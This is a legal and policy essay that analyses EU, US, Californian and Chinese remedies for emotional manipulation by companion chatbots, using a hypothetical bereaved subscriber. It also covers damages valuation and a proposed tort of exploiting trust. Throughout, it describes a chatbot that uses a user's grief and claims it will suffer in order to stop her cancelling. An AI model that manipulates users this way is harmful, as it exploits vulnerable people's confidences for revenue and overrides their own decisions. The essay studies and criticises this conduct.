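On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new law would apply directly in every member state and let the Commission itself investigate some widespread infringements. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after the law enters into force.

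Article 10 of the proposal would ban any business from using an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A similar ban already exists, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices covered by the GDPR or the current consumer directive. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as an unfair practice, so consumers could seek the usual remedies.

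The proposal also lists ten deceptive designs. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that one of them is repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions. One plea might not qualify, but Maria would have a strong argument if the chatbot pleaded with her each time she tried to cancel.

Two proposed changes to the definitions would help her too. The proposal expressly treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, and recognises that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The first change would mainly help users of free chatbots, who may lose hours without paying anything. The second would cover serious misfortunes that impair a consumer's judgement, so a court could ask how the plea would affect a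 bereaved person instead of an average one. Sibony and her co-authors see both changes as clarifications of existing law, so claimants can already argue for them.

The rules on dependence are weaker. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would recognise that endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive use, but companies would mostly just have to provide an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that companies could use the switch as a defence against claims of manipulation. Her concern is reasonable for companion chatbots,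 because dependent users are the least likely to use the switch.

The KIDS Act would go further, but only for minors. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companion chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". General-purpose chatbots would have the same duty. Roeingh asks how a company can test for a harm that may develop only over time. This is a serious problem because the longest trials of attachment have so far lasted about a month. An adult like Maria would benefit only if the company changed its product for everyone.

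### Software as a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like American product law, it imposes strict liability on manufacturers. Member states must put the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. Claimants generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the delay could affect claims in Austria.

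The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a point the parties had to argue about in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. But Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) points out that information is still not a product in EU law. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the CJEU held that inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

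It is unclear whether a chatbot's messages are information of this kind or part of how the product works. Treating them as part of the product is more convincing for a companion chatbot, which produces the conversation and has little use without it, whereas the newspaper only carried advice that someone else had written. Treating them as information is more plausible when a chatbot gives someone a wrong medical fact, because that closely resembles the horseradish article.

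### Why Maria's diagnosis matters

The directive compensates death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of some data. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, such damage affects a person's general state of health and may require treatment. A breach of privacy alone is not enough. Maria has no diagnosis, so her shame does not qualify. Her fees do not qualify either, because the directive does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises.

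Suppose another subscriber receives the same plea and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with depression. She could claim for therapy and lost earnings, and for her suffering if national law compensates it. She would have to prove that the chatbot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused or worsened her depression. Her claim would not depend on showing that anyone at the company was careless or intended to hurt her.

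Several rules would make this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of cancellation messages. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the company refuses, or if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. She could argue that the ban in Article 5 of the AI Act is such a rule. If the court agreed, a breach of Article 5 would help her win her claim, even though the article itself gives victims no right to sue.

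The court must also presume causation if she has established a defect and her illness is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. This would be difficult to show for depression, because Kirk and colleagues found no effect on depression after a month of using a warm chatbot. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she can instead show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with medical records showing that she was already depressed and that her condition did not change.

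### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Did the company break the rules in Maria's case? | Who can enforce them? | Can Maria get money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably, by using her bereavement to keep her subscribed | Data protection authorities, Maria, approved organisations | Yes, for distress and fees caused by the misuse of her data |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Uncertain: the technique fits, but her own harm is probably too small | Market surveillance authorities; approved organisations can also sue | Not under the Act itself |
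| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably, if the plea would significantly impair an average consumer's freedom of choice | Consumer authorities, courts, Maria, approved organisations | Yes for fees; for distress, it depends on national law |
| Product Liability Directive | The chatbot may be defective, but her harm is outside the directive | Injured people, approved organisations | No, unless she develops a medically recognised illness |

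## Should the law create a right not to be manipulated?

There is a good case for a narrow right against companies that exploit trust they have invited, and a much weaker one for a general right not to be manipulated. None of the laws covered so far lets Maria sue simply because the chatbot manipulated her. She has to present her complaint as a misuse of data, an aggressive commercial practice or undue influence, and each of these leaves out part of what happened.

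### Manipulation as theft

Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, defends a moral right not to be manipulated on two grounds. The first is Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. Manipulators violate it when they deprive people of agency and disregard their autonomy. The second is welfarist, based on how well people's lives go. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so a manipulator who replaces their choice with his own will often leave them worse off.

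The two grounds can lead to different answers. Suppose a chatbot invents a frightening story to get a user to take her heart medicine. A Kantian would object even if the story saved her life, but a welfarist might not. In Maria's case both would object, because the company overrode her decision for revenue and she was the better judge of whether she still wanted a companion.

Sunstein concludes that manipulation is sometimes a form of theft, and that the law should forbid theft whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation. The comparison fits Maria's 160 euros better than her shame, since the company obtained money she had decided to stop paying, and nobody can give her back the eight months. Sunstein also accepts that a legal right is harder to justify than a moral one, partly because manipulation is hard to define.

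A further problem with the welfarist ground is that if a message changes what someone wants, she may now be getting what she wants. Zarsky's *Privacy and Manipulation in the Digital Age* considers a reply based on second-order preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that he didn't. Similarly, Maria may have wanted to stay when she read the plea, while still wishing to be free of the subscription. This reply works for her because she had already tried to cancel, but it is less helpful for a user who has never thought about leaving.

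### Duties for companies that invite trust

Other proposals rely more on the relationship between the company and the user than on a definition of manipulation. The law already imposes a duty of loyalty on trustees, lawyers and some other advisers. They must put their clients' interests first and may not secretly profit from their position. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* cites a proposal by the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards for a similar duty on companies that collect personal data.

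This would help Maria in two ways. She would have to prove only that the company used her confidences against her, not that the plea was outrageous. And common law courts can make a disloyal trustee hand over his profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing, so a company could not keep its gains from manipulation that caused little measurable harm.

It is hard to decide what loyalty requires. A loyal companion might tell Maria that two hours a day is too much, which some users would welcome and others would find insulting. *AI companions risk over regulation with state legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises a North Carolina bill that would impose a duty of loyalty on chatbot platforms. It argues that the duty is vague, and that companies afraid of being sued might make companions harder for everyone to use. This is a strong objection to a duty to act in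 users' best interests, but a weaker one to a duty not to use a person's confidences to stop her from leaving.

Huntington looks to family law. People need close relationships, but attachment also leaves them open to abuse, especially when the other person has more power. Legislators therefore regulate marriage, parenting and violence between partners. Huntington argues that the same concerns apply to companion chatbots, because users experience the relationship as real while a company controls it, and the company keeps that power if legislators do nothing.

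She wants regulators to borrow the aims and methods of family law, for example by requiring companies to meet standards before they sell therapy chatbots. She does not want users to sue under it. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* lists questions that regulators could ask under her approach, including whether users can detach, on which Maria's company does badly, and whether a company tells users that its chatbot's empathy is synthetic.

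Huntington also offers a useful way to limit regulation. The state regulates people who sell therapy but not friends who give advice about mental health. A similar distinction would cover guilt trips from a company that sells companionship but not from a sister.

The comparison with family law has limits, some of which Huntington acknowledges. Family law does not regulate friendship, the relationship many companions most resemble. She replies that its scope can expand, as it did when legislators extended laws on partner violence from spouses to people who live together or date. Family law also does little about purely emotional harm between adults, which is a bigger problem for Maria. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, Huntington says that defining emotional abuse is subjective and involves protected speech. Her approach therefore supports rules on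 how companies design companions, especially for children, more than it supports a right for adults to sue.

### How a court would apply the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, comes close to treating manipulation as a harm in itself. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

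The bill would let people sue AI developers for harms including physical injury, financial loss, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". Maria could argue that the plea distorted her behaviour because she had decided to cancel and then did not. The EU's AI Act uses similar words but also requires significant harm. Under the American bill, the distortion itself counts as the harm, so a claimant could in principle win compensation for loss of autonomy without proving distress or expense.

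The "highly offensive" standard comes from the privacy torts, and a jury would usually decide whether the facts meet it. Jurors might well be offended that a company used a customer's bereavement to keep her paying a monthly fee. They would be less likely to be offended if the chatbot had only said that it would miss her.

It is unclear whether the distress must be highly offensive too. American courts sometimes apply a phrase at the end of a list to every item and sometimes only to the last one. "Highly offensive distress" makes little sense, which suggests that the phrase qualifies only the distortion. But on that reading even mild emotional distress would count, so a court worried about trivial claims might prefer the stricter reading.

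Maria would also have to prove that the company was at fault or that its product was defective. If she argued that the company had designed the chatbot carelessly, she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk, and that the chatbot was not reasonably safe without it. She could easily describe an alternative in which the chatbot simply confirmed the cancellation. Flourish let users go without emotional tactics in the tests by De Freitas and colleagues. It would be harder to convince a judge that a guilt trip makes a product unsafe, since "unsafe" usually refers to physical danger.

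Other clauses would help her. The bill's definition of "design" includes a system's unexpected behaviours, so the company could be liable even if nobody had planned the plea. Companies could not enforce terms that waive users' rights or rule out a legal procedure, which would probably make many arbitration clauses and bans on class actions unenforceable. The court could also order the company to pay her lawyer.

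### What California's laws cover

California already lets some chatbot users claim a minimum sum. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, allows a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation to recover her actual damages or 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever is greater, plus her lawyer's fees. This would make a small case worth bringing, but Maria could not sue under the law because her case involves no violation of it.

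SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. No clause prohibits manipulation, and Maria always knew that her companion was software.

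The law also leaves courts to decide what counts as one violation. If a child uses a chatbot for nine hours without a reminder, his parents might claim $1,000 for the session or $3,000 for three missed reminders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that companies may be unsure which products the law covers, because people may disagree about whether repeated contact with a chatbot amounts to a sustained relationship.

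In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them is SB 1119 (final text on GovBuddy, 2026). Legislators changed the bill several times, and its June version tried to define a form of manipulation.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), that version defined a chatbot as "sycophantic" if it validated a user's wishes with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. It was "excessively" sycophantic if the validation went so far that it would probably do real damage to the user's ability to make their own decisions. Companies would have had to prevent chatbots from giving such replies to children.

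That definition would not have covered the plea even if Maria had been 15, because the chatbot opposed her wish to leave instead of validating it. But the June version also required companies to stop chatbots from telling children that the chatbots were sentient or discouraging children from taking breaks. "I will suffer if you go" arguably does both. A judge can apply these specific bans much more easily than a general test of impaired autonomy.

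| Text | Clause closest to Maria's case | Who could claim | What they could get | Maria's likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | Highly offensive distortion of behaviour | Individuals, groups, attorneys general | Damages or restitution, and legal fees | Possible, if the court finds the chatbot not reasonably safe |
| SB 243 (California) | Notice that the chatbot is not human | Anyone with an injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and legal fees | Fails: no violation |
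| SB 1119 (California, June 2026 version) | Bans on claiming sentience and discouraging breaks | Minors who suffer actual harm, their parents, public prosecutors | Actual and punitive damages for minors; civil penalties of up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation | Fails: she is an adult |

Other states have mostly required companies to give users information. New York's law makes chatbots disclose that they are not human and refer users who mention self-harm to a crisis line, and Utah has privacy and disclosure rules. Huntington considers this approach inadequate, because people become attached to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, as Maria did.

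### Proposals in China and Europe

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment. The draft would ban companies from using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from designing services to make users dependent. Companies would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave an emotional companion, and stop the service when a user asks to leave.

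The last rule covers Maria's complaint almost exactly, and a regulator could check compliance without measuring anyone's feelings. But the draft relies mainly on regulators, so it would do more to prevent another plea than to compensate her for this one. Its bans also extend to political content, so other countries have reason to copy individual rules rather than the whole system.

In 2026, BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, published a report with a legal clinic at Sciences Po. They tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI, and concluded that EU law does not adequately address emotional dependence. They want the AI Act to recognise psychological damage from dependence and emotional manipulation, even without physical harm. They also want liability rules that make it easier for victims to prove their claims and obtain compensation.

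The first demand would not help Maria much, because the Act already covers significant psychological harm and would still give her no claim for compensation. The second would help her more, but only if the new rules covered distress without a diagnosis.

### Can anyone draw the line?

The most serious objection to a general right is that nobody can say clearly where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Zarsky calls the task of defining manipulation "complicated (and perhaps futile)". He narrows the problem to digital practices in which a company tailors a message to one person using data about her, adjusts it in response to feedback, uses advanced data analysis, and often does all this without her knowledge. The plea Maria received was tailored, and she probably did not know how the company had developed it. But a helpful book recommendation can have all four features, so these features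 alone do not show which messages are wrong.

Zarsky also raises the deeper problem that contracts, elections and markets all depend on the assumption that adults make their own decisions. If courts readily accepted that a message could overcome someone's judgement, many ordinary agreements would be open to challenge. He expects courts to make only narrow exceptions, as they already do for undue influence.

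Supporters of a right can reply that tort law contains many vague standards, including "reasonable care" and "highly offensive". But a company can usually learn what reasonable care requires from earlier cases and industry practice, and there are few such guides to manipulation. A better reply is to propose banning particular conduct, such as using a customer's bereavement to dissuade her from cancelling. Such bans would not cover new techniques until legislators or judges added them, but companies would know what to avoid.

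### Free speech

In the United States, a right not to be manipulated might violate the First Amendment. The closest precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records that helped drug companies tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that a state may not restrict speech because it persuades people too well. The court described the doctors as sophisticated and experienced, but Zarsky suspects that doctors are easier to influence than it assumed.

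Maria has a better precedent in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), where the court upheld the punishment of a lawyer who had solicited young accident victims in person. Zarsky reports that the legal scholar Ryan Calo would extend this reasoning to digital messages that target people's vulnerabilities. The reasoning fits a chatbot that privately approaches a grieving user about a payment, though a court might distinguish *Ohralik* because lawyers have special professional duties.

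A rule about conduct would be safer still. If a law required every subscription business to process a cancellation immediately, the company could still say what it liked to Maria, but it could not keep charging her while it did so. (The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to decide at an early stage that a chatbot's output was speech, so companies cannot be certain of this defence either.)

### Too many claims, or too few

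A fixed sum for every user could bankrupt a company over messages that many users ignored. If a company sends pleas to 100,000 subscribers and each can claim 1,000 dollars, it would owe 100 million dollars. That is several times what it earned if each subscriber paid only about 160 euros extra.

Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring each claimant to prove that the message changed her decision. But hardly anyone would sue without a minimum award or payment of legal fees, and for claims as small as Maria's, too few lawsuits is a more likely problem than too many.

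Companies might also respond by removing useful features. Huntington describes a New York state programme that gives free AI companions to older people, who report good experiences with them. If a company could be sued whenever a chatbot mentioned a bereavement, it might stop the chatbot from discussing grief at all. A right should cover how the company uses what a user confides, but still allow the chatbot to remember it and offer comfort.

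Some would leave the problem to the market. Users dislike manipulation, so companies that practise it may lose customers, as the goodbye experiments suggest. Zarsky doubts this is enough, because tailored manipulation is hard for outsiders to detect and competitors rarely expose it. For example, he notes that cautious lenders seldom warn customers about rivals' credit cards with low introductory rates.

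Regulators are in some ways better placed than courts. They can inspect a company's records, act before anyone falls ill and deal with thousands of small harms together. But they may have other priorities. Zarsky notes that the US Federal Trade Commission concentrates on deceptive advertising, although it also has authority over unfair advertising. The sensible solution is for regulators to enforce rules on design and for individuals to have a limited claim of their own, so that a victim still has a remedy when the regulator does nothing.

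### What a narrow tort might require

American courts have been reluctant to accept broad rights to sue. In 1894, the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a person who intentionally harms another should be liable unless he can justify it. A few states adopted a version of this idea, called prima facie tort, but it never became important. Courts instead created specific, named torts with strict limits, such as intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED) and the privacy torts.

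Some tort scholars expect new liability for intangible harm to develop in the same way. Courts will want elements they can apply to routine facts, losses they can value, and enough cases to work out the details. They are also less likely to create a tort where legislation already deals with the problem. New laws for children may make judges less willing to help adults, because the most sympathetic claimants will already have a remedy.

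A tort of exploiting trust might require a claimant to prove four things:

1. The company invited her to trust its system, for example by selling it as a companion.
2. The system exploited a particular vulnerability that she had revealed or the company had detected.
3. This changed a specific decision that was hers to make, and caused her financial loss or real distress.
4. The company profited from the change, and either designed the system to produce it or should have known that it did.

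The first element excludes relatives and most advertisers. The second excludes general pleas, and the third lets the court investigate a particular decision rather than judge the whole relationship. Under the fourth, the claimant would not have to identify an employee who wanted to distress her.

Maria has an easy case if the company told its chatbot to mention users' losses when they tried to cancel, and the chat log shows that she changed her mind immediately afterwards. The company sold her a companion, used her bereavement, got her to reverse her decision and collected the fees. It could still dispute how many of the eight months resulted from the plea. A subscriber whose chatbot said only "I will suffer if you go" would fail on the second element, even if he felt just as ashamed.

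Suppose a lonely widower talks to a chatbot for four hours every evening. It is warm and attentive and never asks him to stay. The company has trained it to maximise the time people spend with it, and after a year he has stopped seeing his friends. He was invited to trust it, the company profits from his loneliness, and its records show that many users behave as he does. But he never decided to stop using the chatbot or to give up his friends, so he cannot point to a decision that it changed.

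A court could drop that requirement and allow claims for a gradual change of habits. It would then have to explain how the chatbot differs from a television series that fills his evenings, and he would need evidence that the chatbot, rather than his grief, had isolated him. He would probably lose under the narrow tort, although his harm may be much worse than Maria's. A regulator could do more for him by restricting designs that reward long sessions, without having to prove why any one user withdrew from his friends.

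## How is such a harm turned into a sum of money?

Suppose Maria wins, and the court finds that the plea kept her subscribed for all eight months. The company owes her the 160 euros in fees shown on her bank statements. She has no such record of her shame or the choice she lost, so the court needs a way to price them. Judges mostly follow earlier awards, though some remedies depend on what the company gained. Economists infer a price from people's choices, or from how satisfied they are with their lives. For Maria, these methods produce sums from 6 euros to more than 17,000.

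The calculations below treat eight months as 240 days, or 480 hours at two hours a day. They use round exchange rates of 1.15 euros to the pound and 0.85 euros to the dollar.

### Earlier awards and official scales

Judges usually value suffering by finding past cases with similar harm, adjusting those awards for inflation, and going higher or lower to reflect the differences. This helps similar claimants receive similar sums. But the first judge to set an award had no earlier case to compare it with, and later awards depend on the figure that judge chose.

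English employment tribunals use an official scale called the Vento bands, named after a police officer who won a sex discrimination case in 2002. According to Moore Barlow's *Vento bands update for 2026/2027*, the bands cover hurt, distress and humiliation in discrimination and whistleblowing cases, and any psychiatric injury is compensated separately. For claims made since 6 April 2026, the Employment Tribunals' *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury* (2026) sets a lower band of £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases. The middle band goes up to £37,700 and the upper band to £62,900, which only the most exceptional cases can exceed.

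Maria's distress is the kind of harm the Vento bands measure, but *Halliday v Creation Consumer Finance* (2013) is a better comparison because she is a customer, not an employee who has suffered discrimination. In that case, the Court of Appeal awarded £750 for distress to a man whose lender had sent wrong information about him to a credit agency. The lower Vento band would give Maria between about 1,500 and 14,500 euros, but the court did not find discrimination awards a helpful guide, because discrimination usually also deprives the victim of equal opportunities.

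For diagnosed illness, judges in England and Wales consult the Judicial College Guidelines, a book of compensation brackets based on past awards. *18th edition of Judicial College Guidelines published* (Folan, Allchorne and Fuller, 2026) reports that the new edition raised the figures by about 8.26 per cent for inflation, and that the brackets do not bind any court. The lowest bracket for general psychiatric harm was £1,880 to £7,150 in the previous edition, so the same increase would make it roughly £2,000 to £7,700. A claimant's place within that bracket depends on how long the illness lasted and how much it affected her sleep and daily life.

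The brackets for victims of abuse are much higher, from £12,850 to £197,440 according to Keoghs' *Damages in abuse claims* (2026). Judges can also award damages for injury to feelings on top of damages for psychiatric injury. In the case described in Clyde & Co's *EWJ v TVP*, the court awarded £135,000 for psychiatric injury and another £25,000 to cover injury to feelings and aggravated damages, which compensate for the extra hurt caused by especially bad conduct.

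The two scales seem inconsistent. An employee with hurt feelings but no illness can receive £12,600 within the lowest Vento band, while a person with a mild psychiatric illness can expect less than £8,000. Discrimination awards evidently reflect the seriousness of the wrong as well as the amount of suffering, although both scales are officially meant to compensate for harm.

German lawyers use commercially published tables that list thousands of past awards by type of injury. The tables are most useful for broken bones and scars, where many claimants have had nearly the same injury. They offer little guidance on shame without illness, because German courts seldom compensate it outside data protection and personality rights cases. For Maria, the nearest German figure is the roughly 100 euros that the BGH thought appropriate for loss of control over leaked data.

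### Sums by the day

In some American states, a lawyer may suggest a daily rate to the jury and multiply it by the number of days the client suffered. Maria's 240 days would come to 1,200 euros at 5 euros a day, or 12,000 euros at 50 euros a day. Because the lawyer makes up the rate, the result is less precise than the multiplication makes it look.

New Jersey's Supreme Court forbade such arguments in *Botta v. Brunner* (1958), reasoning that pain has no market price. Germany had a similar dispute after an appeal court in Frankfurt began calculating awards from fixed daily rates, such as 150 euros in intensive care and 100 euros on an ordinary ward. The BGH rejected this method in 2022 because judges must assess an injury as a whole.

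A daily rate also treats every day as equally bad. Maria probably enjoyed some of her conversations and felt most ashamed when she realised why she had stayed. But a daily rate makes jurors consider how long the harm lasted, which they might otherwise neglect.

### Fixed and presumed sums

The law can avoid measuring a harm by presuming that it exists, and libel is the best-known example. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, most American states let the victim of a libel recover damages without proving a particular financial loss. But under the First Amendment, a private person who sues over a matter of public concern and proves only carelessness must show some actual harm, such as damage to her reputation that led to financial loss or distress.

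The presumption makes sense because people who think less of someone after hearing a rumour rarely tell her, so she may be unable to trace the damage. A similar argument applies to users who never discover that a chatbot manipulated them, but it is weaker for Maria, who can testify about her own feelings. The presumption also gives jurors no method for choosing a figure. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a false credit report had reached only five subscribers, and the US Supreme Court let stand an award of $50,000 in presumed damages plus $300,000 in punitive damages.

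The same court refused to presume damages in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), where a school had suspended students without a proper hearing. It held that if the suspensions were justified and the students proved no actual injury, they should receive no more than one dollar. An American court that treated lost autonomy the same way would award Maria one dollar for the lost choice and require her to prove any other harm.

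Besides the £15,000 conventional award in *Rees*, English law has a fixed sum for bereavement, which Parliament set at £15,120 in 2020. A widow receives the same amount whether she was devoted to her husband or about to leave him, which spares families an unpleasant inquiry into how much they grieved. But the idea of a conventional award doesn't determine the right amount. Maria would receive 17,250 euros if the *Rees* sum were applied, which is plainly too much for a plea about a subscription, and a judge who wanted a smaller fixed sum would have to invent one.

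With statutory damages, legislators make that choice. California's companion chatbot law uses 1,000 dollars per violation. At that rate, a similar law against manipulation would give Maria 850 euros for one plea. If the chatbot pleaded every month for eight months and each plea counted separately, she would receive 6,800 euros, though her distress might be much the same.

### A fee for permission

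Some remedies base the sum on what the company did. English courts sometimes award negotiating damages, the fee that the claimant could reasonably have charged for permission to do what the defendant did. The remedy goes back to *Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes* (1974), in which developers had built houses where a covenant forbade them. The judge did not want to demolish people's homes, and the neighbouring estate had lost no value, so he awarded 5 per cent of the developers' expected profit as a fair price for relaxing the covenant. The UKSC Blog notes that the remedy attracts claimants because they do not have to show any loss.

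The UK Supreme Court restricted negotiating damages in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). A woman had sold her share of a care business, promised not to compete with it, and set up a rival. Lord Reed held that negotiating damages for breach of contract are available only if the breach made the claimant lose "a valuable asset created or protected by the right which was infringed". The law firm Stewarts explains that a claimant cannot choose them merely because ordinary loss is hard to prove. Confidential information can be such an asset, so Maria could argue that her account of her bereavement was one. Her freedom to cancel is less likely to qualify, because she could not have sold it.

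If serving her costs the company 5 euros a month, it makes a profit of 15 euros a month, or 120 euros over the eight extra months. It would not sensibly pay more than that for permission to use her grief. A fee of 5 per cent of the profit would be 6 euros, and an even split would give her 60 euros.

Maria would probably have wanted far more. Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* and found that the median person would pay 5 dollars a month to keep their data private but demand 80 dollars a month to give access to it. People demanded more when reminded that the data included health information. Eighty dollars a month for eight months is about 544 euros, so Maria and the company would never have reached a deal. Courts ignore this difficulty and imagine two reasonable people who do agree on a price. That approach suits a dispute between neighbours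 over a building plot much better than it suits Maria's case, because she would not have sold the company access to her grief at any price.

### Giving up the profit

Disgorgement requires the defendant to hand over the profit it made from the wrong. Here the company would hand over its entire profit of 120 euros, which is less than Maria's refund because the company may deduct its costs. She could not claim both the profit and the refund, since the profit comes out of the fees she would get back.

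The remedy is more useful to someone who has no fees to recover. In *In re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2020), an American appeal court let users sue for profits that Facebook had allegedly made by tracking them on other websites, even though the users had lost no money. A user of a free AI companion could make the same argument about advertising revenue. It is difficult, however, to decide which profits came from the wrongdoing. A company that trains its next model on a million conversations earns something from each of them, but nobody can work out how much it earned from Maria's.

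Disgorgement lets the court work from the company's accounts without having to examine anyone's feelings. But because the award is based on the company's gain, it compensates hurt feelings only by chance. If an AI system's plea humiliated a user but failed to keep her subscribed, the company would earn nothing from it and have nothing to hand over.

### Paying people to leave

Economists estimate what a thing is worth to people by studying the trades they would make. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to give it up. In textbook theory the two amounts should be similar, but in many experiments willingness to accept is about twice willingness to pay, because people dislike losing what they already have.

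The gap is large for social media. In *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, Sunstein (2026) reports that the median Facebook user in a nationally representative American survey would pay 5 dollars a month to use the site but wanted 99 dollars to stop. Sunstein suggests that some people gave low answers to protest against paying for something that had always been free. Other low answers may have come from people who regard their time on the site as wasted.

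These people only answered questions, but in other studies researchers paid some participants to leave social media platforms. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), Aral, Benzell and colleagues told participants that some of them would receive the price they named if they deactivated their accounts, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. The average price for a month ranged from 78 dollars for X to 101 dollars for Facebook, and people who spent more time on a platform generally asked for more money to leave it.

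An earlier experiment, which Sunstein also discusses, tested whether users were right about what Facebook was worth to them. Hunt Allcott and three other economists asked 2,743 users how much money they would want in return for leaving Facebook for a month, and the median was 100 dollars. They took the 61 per cent who would leave for less than 102 dollars and paid a random half of them to leave. Those who left became slightly happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed. Yet they still wanted a median of about 86 dollars to stay away for another month.

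People may have stuck close to their first figure or failed to notice a small improvement. Sunstein adds that they may value things other than feeling good, since those who left Facebook also knew less about politics. None of these explanations makes the 86 dollars a good measure of how much Facebook improved their lives.

Sunstein says the students who wanted money to leave social media by themselves, but would pay for everyone to leave, were in a "product trap". For a month without TikTok, they wanted an average of 59 dollars in the first case and would pay an average of 28 dollars in the second. Maria's friends were not on her companion app, so this trap does not explain why she stayed.

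In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a sum between 1 and 500 dollars. The estimated mean price was 124.50 dollars, but the median was about 11 dollars, because a minority wanted very large sums, and twelve per cent refused even 500 dollars.

Maria's company could multiply the mean by eight and argue that the service gave her almost 1,000 dollars' worth of benefit. Using the median instead gives about 92 dollars. Neither figure should be given much weight, because her attempt to cancel is better evidence of what the service was worth to her. It shows that she valued another month at less than its price of 20 euros at the time.

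### The price of using too much

Another approach prices only the use that people regret. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) define addiction as habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, where a person uses something more than she would have chosen in advance. They used a phone app to record how long about 2,000 American adults spent on social media and web browsers.

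To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants 2.50 dollars for every hour they cut from their phone use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used their phones 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks they used them 12 minutes a day less. To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits that they could not easily override. Most set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they would have given up 4.20 dollars to keep the tool for three weeks.

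The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the loss at about 4.62 dollars per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents for each excess hour. The figure is low because users regret most excess minutes only slightly and also get something from them.

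At the same rate, Maria's 240 days would cost her about 53 dollars, or 45 euros. But the participants wanted to use their phones less, while Maria wanted to stop altogether. All of her 120 minutes a day were therefore excess, two and a half times the participants' 48. If the demand curve is a straight line, as in the model, the loss grows with the square of the excess, so hers would be 6.25 times as large, or about 280 euros. This assumes that her wish for company declines with each extra minute as other people's wish for Facebook does, which nobody has tested.

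The estimate does not include shame or the insult of having her bereavement used against her. It treats overuse as a poor choice by the user, regardless of who encouraged it.

### Why a dependent user names the wrong price

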